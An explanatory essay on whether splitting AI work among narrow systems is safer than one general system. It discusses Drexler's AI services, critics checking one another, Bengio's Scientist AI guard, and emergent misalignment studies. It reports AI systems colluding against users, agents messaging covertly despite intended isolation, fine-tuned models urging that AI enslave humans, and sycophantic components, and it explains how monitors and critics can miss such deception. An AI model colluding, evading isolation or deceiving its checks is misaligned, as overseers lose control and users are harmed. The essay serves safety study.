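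*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a division of roles in choosing epilepsy drugs. Its system, MANANA, reads the notes on children with epilepsy at two groups of clinics in Uganda and suggests three drug combinations. A case counts as a success if one of the three exactly matches what the doctor prescribed.

In the single version, one model follows a list of rules learned from earlier mistakes. In the team version, the system creates specialist agents that each look for one kind of evidence in the notes and report it to the model that makes the suggestions. The agents are all copies of the same model with different instructions. The table compares the two versions over three visits in each of two groups of patients, which gives six scores for each model.

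| Model | Scores that rose with a team | Unchanged | Scores that fell | Average change (percentage points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 0 | 5 | −2.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 6 | −7.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 | 0 | 1 | +3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 0 | 2 | +0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 1 | 0 | +2.5 |

The two smallest models did worse as teams. Rajesh and colleagues report that these models often struggled to create useful specialists and to write clear instructions for them. A team has to be good at organising itself as well as at the task, so dividing the work doesn't necessarily make up for weak models. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since gpt-oss-20b gained more than larger models.

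Another of their comparisons favours separate roles more clearly. Two neurologists reviewed a single agent's mistakes and found recurring ones, such as treating an old prescription as current or recommending drugs that local patients couldn't easily get. The researchers then designed a council of agents by hand, with a specialist for each kind of mistake and a pharmacologist to check the final suggestions for safety. With the same underlying model, the council scored 5 to 8 points higher on all six measures than one long prompt containing all the specialists' instructions. But the council also made many more calls to the model, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

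This is good evidence that one model can benefit from playing several roles in separate sessions. But experts who had studied the model's errors designed the council, and a team that assigns roles without that knowledge may not do as well.

The doctor's prescription is an imperfect standard because it also depends on which drugs a clinic has in stock. No program can check whether a child is getting the best treatment, so Rajesh and colleagues added a way to decide which cases need a specialist. MANANA keeps several versions of its instructions from different stages of learning and combines the suggestions they produce. Its confidence is high when the suggestions match, and a person should take over when they differ.

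Across all cases, the system's first choice matched the doctor's 70% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. In the half of cases where it was most confident, the figures were 90% and 95%. Some of the remaining mismatches are cases where every version agreed on the same wrong answer, which this method can't detect. Rajesh and colleagues calculated these figures after the fact, so a clinic would have to choose its own cut-off in advance and keep checking that it still worked as its patients changed.

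## Whether many narrow systems are safer than one general system

A team of models can do harm by making a mistake, such as recommending an unsuitable drug. Some writers worry about a worse failure, in which a very capable AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it. They think developers could avoid this by dividing its abilities among many narrow systems, since a program that only translates documents has little opportunity to do anything else. But programs that are harmless on their own can do harm together, and in recent experiments, training a model on a narrow task has sometimes made its conduct worse in general.

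### General ability without a general agent

The fullest version of the idea is Comprehensive AI Services, from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler describes a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and theorem proving, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. Many people who worried about advanced AI had instead imagined a single agent that improves itself and acts in the world to achieve its goals. No single service in Drexler's collection can do everything, but the collection as a whole is general because one of its services is developing new ones. If people need a system that designs bridges and none exists, the collection can produce one.

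The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals that concern the future. A system with a short task, such as translating a text, gains nothing from existing next year, however intelligent it is, because its task ends when the translation is done.

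Drexler also thinks stronger optimisation can make a system safer. If a developer penalises the use of computing power, any planning that doesn't help with the task lowers the system's score, so training tends to remove it. Similarly, a car optimised for racing can't carry forty passengers, even without a rule against it. But the argument works only for bounded tasks. If the task is to maximise a company's profits indefinitely, the same pressure favours long-term planning, and Drexler regards that use as very dangerous.

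His services also don't change as they work. A separate development process gathers experience from many copies of a service, builds an improved version and tests it before release.

A system built for a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A good translator benefits from knowing about chemistry, history and human motives, and Drexler would let a translation system know all of this. His proposal therefore differs from the simpler idea of limiting each model to one subject. A supporter of that idea guessed in an online discussion that many one-subject models would be 95% as useful as one model that knew every subject, and 20% as dangerous. The commenter admitted having no real evidence and cited the success of mixtures of experts only as a weak sign, but a mixture of experts is a single model. People can also misuse a combination of models that each seem safe alone.

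### Parts that check one another

Because some systems may be untrustworthy, Drexler wants several different systems to propose answers and several others to criticise them, so that a single critic can expose a deceptive proposal. Very capable systems might collude against the people who use them, but Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that developers can control.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
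|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even if some systems refuse to join | One refusal spoils it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| They make repeated decisions that all of them can observe | Each makes a single decision, mostly unobserved |
| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack much of this knowledge |

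He adds that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. Varied proposals and critics improve the answers, a fixed system with no memory is easier to test, and a system rarely needs information beyond its own task.

The protection this gives depends on how different the critics are, because adding critics doesn't help if they all miss the same deceptions. Marjanović and colleagues found very similar errors in models from different companies, so developers would have to test how much their critics' errors overlap.

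Developers also can't assume that agents are separate just because they intended them to be. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident doesn't test Drexler's design, because the agents weren't specialists with opposing roles.

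### Whether useful work divides into small tasks

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, raises the dilemma that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

One of Ngo's examples of a task that is hard to divide among services is writing his own commentary. He had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A developer could let training decide how to divide such a task, but then people might not understand what each part did, and Drexler's safety case requires every service to have a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo says, we could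 call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

Ngo also asks what would combine the services. Combining them for an unfamiliar job requires a broad understanding of the world, and a long project needs something to monitor it from beginning to end. An overseer that did this would have wide knowledge, long-term plans and the use of many powerful services, so it would look much like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such an arrangement could compete.

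Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* treats this as a question about efficient size. Drexler and his critics seem to agree that people can observe and control the connections between services more easily than activity within them. They disagree about how large a "lump" of tasks must be before splitting it becomes wasteful. Hanson compares the lumps to companies. Marx and Engels expected competition to leave a few enormous firms, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. Firms do better to keep tasks in-house when those tasks need close coordination with their main decisions, and often do better to buy in the rest.

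Hanson also quotes two sceptics. Rohin Shah observes that in fields such as computer vision, networks trained on a whole task have beaten systems assembled from separate parts. Peter McCluskey imagines people using AI services to cure cancer and stopping to check that each subtask is compatible with human welfare. He guesses that these checks could delay a cure by hours to months compared with using an agent that did not wait.

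Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but developers now adapt one foundation model to many uses, such as translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He accepted this when he reviewed his proposal after the release of GPT-4. But he thought AI could still be understood as a set of services, because developers and users give such a model a specific role through fine-tuning and prompts. He also acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous agent. He still considered a single powerful agent riskier than an equally capable group of agents with focused tasks.

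Assigning specialised roles to a general model, instead of building specialised systems, weakens the safety case. A translation system that has never learned to break into computers can't do so, whatever a user asks. A general model working as a translator may be able to, and only its training, its instructions and the software around it prevent it from doing so. One general model can fill every role in Drexler's scheme, but developers then have to enforce limits that a narrow system would have had automatically.

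### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different division in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" could cover every subject but would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could also use it to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that chance was too high.

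This approach separates knowledge from action instead of separating subjects. It fits an informal conjecture that an AI system can fully achieve only two of three properties: wide generality, independent pursuit of goals, and reliable alignment with what people want. A narrow system gives up generality, and Bengio's predictor gives up the independent pursuit of goals. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the person who proposed it thinks better methods might overcome this limit.

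The guard needs to assess plans as well as single steps. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes a thousand actions that each have an independent 0.5% chance. Every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is over 99%.

A predictor can also influence the world through the people who read its answers. Drexler argues that if a developer rewards an AI adviser for the results that follow its advice, training favours whatever persuades people to accept that advice. The developer can instead have the adviser forecast the costs, benefits and risks of each option if it were chosen, and reward accurate forecasts. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advice that people find appealing.

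It is also unclear whether a passive system can keep up with an active one. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report points out that natural intelligence involves constantly choosing where to look, which books to read and which part of a problem to try first. If such choices greatly improve a system's predictions, developers will be tempted to let the system make them, and it will become more like an agent. Alexander also expects pressure to build agents because they would be more effective.

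### Narrow training that spoils general conduct

Drexler's argument assumes that training a system for a narrow task mainly affects how it does that task. Betley and colleagues found an exception in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. When they then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment.

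The most informative control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. So the flawed code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code.

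Later work found the same effect outside programming. OpenAI reports that training a model to answer incorrectly in any one of many narrow fields makes it broadly misaligned, while training it to answer correctly does not. The company also produced the effect in its reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong information or insecure code during reinforcement learning. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of up to 36% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and up to 9% for a Llama model with only 1 billion. Gemma 3 12B was more resistant and needed three passes through the training data to reach 10%.

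In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo (2026) suggests that a model trained to give bad answers in one field can become bad in general because this fits the training examples better, and is less sensitive to small disturbances, than giving bad answers only in that field. The model did learn to limit its bad answers to that field when training included an extra penalty based on KL divergence.

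*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of directions already present in the internal state of Qwen2.5-14B. Training on bad examples from each of four unrelated fields drew on these same directions, which seem to represent a kind of character, or "persona". The table shows what happened when the experimenters interfered with them.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
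|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed from the internal state throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with the directions removed from the updates to the weights instead | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added to the internal state | Up to 45.4% |

If a team of specialist models all start from the same base model, they may all contain the same unwanted persona, and bad data in different fields could bring it out in each of them. A medical model might then be a poor check on a financial one. The same experiments also give a reason to worry about general models. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more fields made the model more misaligned in general, so a broad training set does not dilute the problem.

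The effect is less widespread than the early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data instead, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

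The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. A second language model usually marks the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can get quite different scores from another judge or with another threshold. The usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse bad requests, which is a different fault from emergent misalignment, where a model gives bad advice unprompted.

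Other remedies change the training itself. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the researchers later left this instruction out, the models were much less misaligned in all three settings they tested. Presumably the instruction already explained the bad answers, so training did less to change the model's usual character.

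Emergent misalignment is therefore no argument against ordinary specialists, since a model that learns correct chemistry should be safe from it. The risk is greater for specialists that need to learn from harmful examples, such as one that writes flawed code for security tests, and for those whose training data contain many unnoticed errors. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues warn in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the danger can be hard to detect from the training data alone. Dividing the work also means more rounds of fine-tuning, often by people with less experience than the original developer, so someone has to test each specialist outside its own field.

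### Who keeps the whole system honest and harmless

In a single assistant, the network that answers a request can also refuse it or add a warning. Developers of a divided system have to decide which parts will do this. They could train every part to be helpful, honest and harmless, or build a separate expert for each aim into one network, as TrinityX does. A simpler option is to leave the judgement to a final checker and train the other parts only to follow instructions.

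Experiments with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to answer every request, suggest what those other parts might be like. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did after the same fine-tuning, so in this experiment safety training neither caused the misalignment to spread nor protected against it.

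*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines several existing models of this kind and finds more varied problems. Some showed emergent misalignment, and others still refused certain requests. Most were sycophantic, hard to steer and inconsistent in character. The researchers reduced these faults by adding questions about a model's character to its training and by fine-tuning it on specially written documents. But a sycophantic part can make a final checker less reliable, because it may pass on a user's mistake as fact. A developer who removes harmlessness from a part's training can't assume that the part will stay honest.

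A narrow model can't judge the parts of a task it doesn't see, even if it behaves well. Suppose one model shortens a leaflet about a medicine, another translates it and a third lays out the pages. The first removes a warning because it was told to halve the length. The second translates the remaining text faithfully, and the third lays it out clearly and attractively. The patient gets a misleading leaflet even though the second and third models made no mistakes, because neither of them saw the warning.

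The translator could have detected the missing warning if it had been given the original. But Drexler wants each part to receive only the information relevant to its task, partly because this makes collusion harder, and that restriction also makes it harder for a part to detect harm. Developers can give every part the full context and accept a greater risk of collusion, or restrict the context and make something else responsible for the system as a whole.

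Drexler suggests a service that predicts what people would approve of, which other services could consult about their plans. To be useful here, it would have to see the whole plan and know a lot about the world. A divided system therefore probably needs at least one component with general knowledge, although that component does not have to act. Bengio's predictor could fill this role.

People could also keep the responsibility themselves. Drexler expects them to retain strategic decisions, which are less urgent than those in a battle or a financial market and leave time to evaluate an AI system's advice. Ngo is less confident. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep paying a chief executive. It might then connect the systems directly and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler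 agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A group of systems can go wrong even if each one behaves as its developer intended. Suppose two online shops use pricing programs to sell the same rare book. The first shop's program always charges 1% less than its rival, to attract customers. The second's always charges 27% more, because it has no copy in stock and would have to buy one from the first. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they raise the price by about 26% every time both programs update, so a $40 book costs about $38,000 after thirty rounds. Testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

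*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) groups such failures into three kinds. Systems with the same aim may fail to coordinate, systems with different aims may come into conflict, and systems that ought to compete may collude. The bookshops' programs fit none of these perfectly, which suggests that the possible failures are hard to list in advance.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues think general ability might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally capable individually. This is close to Drexler's picture, but they treat it as a source of risk. If a group can have general ability that its members lack, it can also have dangerous abilities that tests of each member may miss. They propose keeping groups of agents inside controlled markets, with rules for transactions, auditable records and a way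 to track each agent's reputation.

Drexler had already acknowledged much of this. He wrote that services might together develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for more research on how to avoid it. He expects such problems to be easier to manage than a single agent that modifies itself, because developers could learn from many small failures. That is plausible for failures that appear early and do limited damage, but a rare combination of services might cause severe damage without any smaller failures beforehand.

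Dividing work among more systems increases risk if each added system can start a harmful action, and reduces it if the added systems can stop one. If each of a hundred systems has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5%. If a harmful action has to pass three independent checkers that each miss 5% of such actions, one in 8,000 gets through. Most real designs would contain systems of both kinds.

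Using one general model everywhere still carries the risks of interaction between systems, because people run many copies of it at once. A fault in one copy may also be present in thousands of others.
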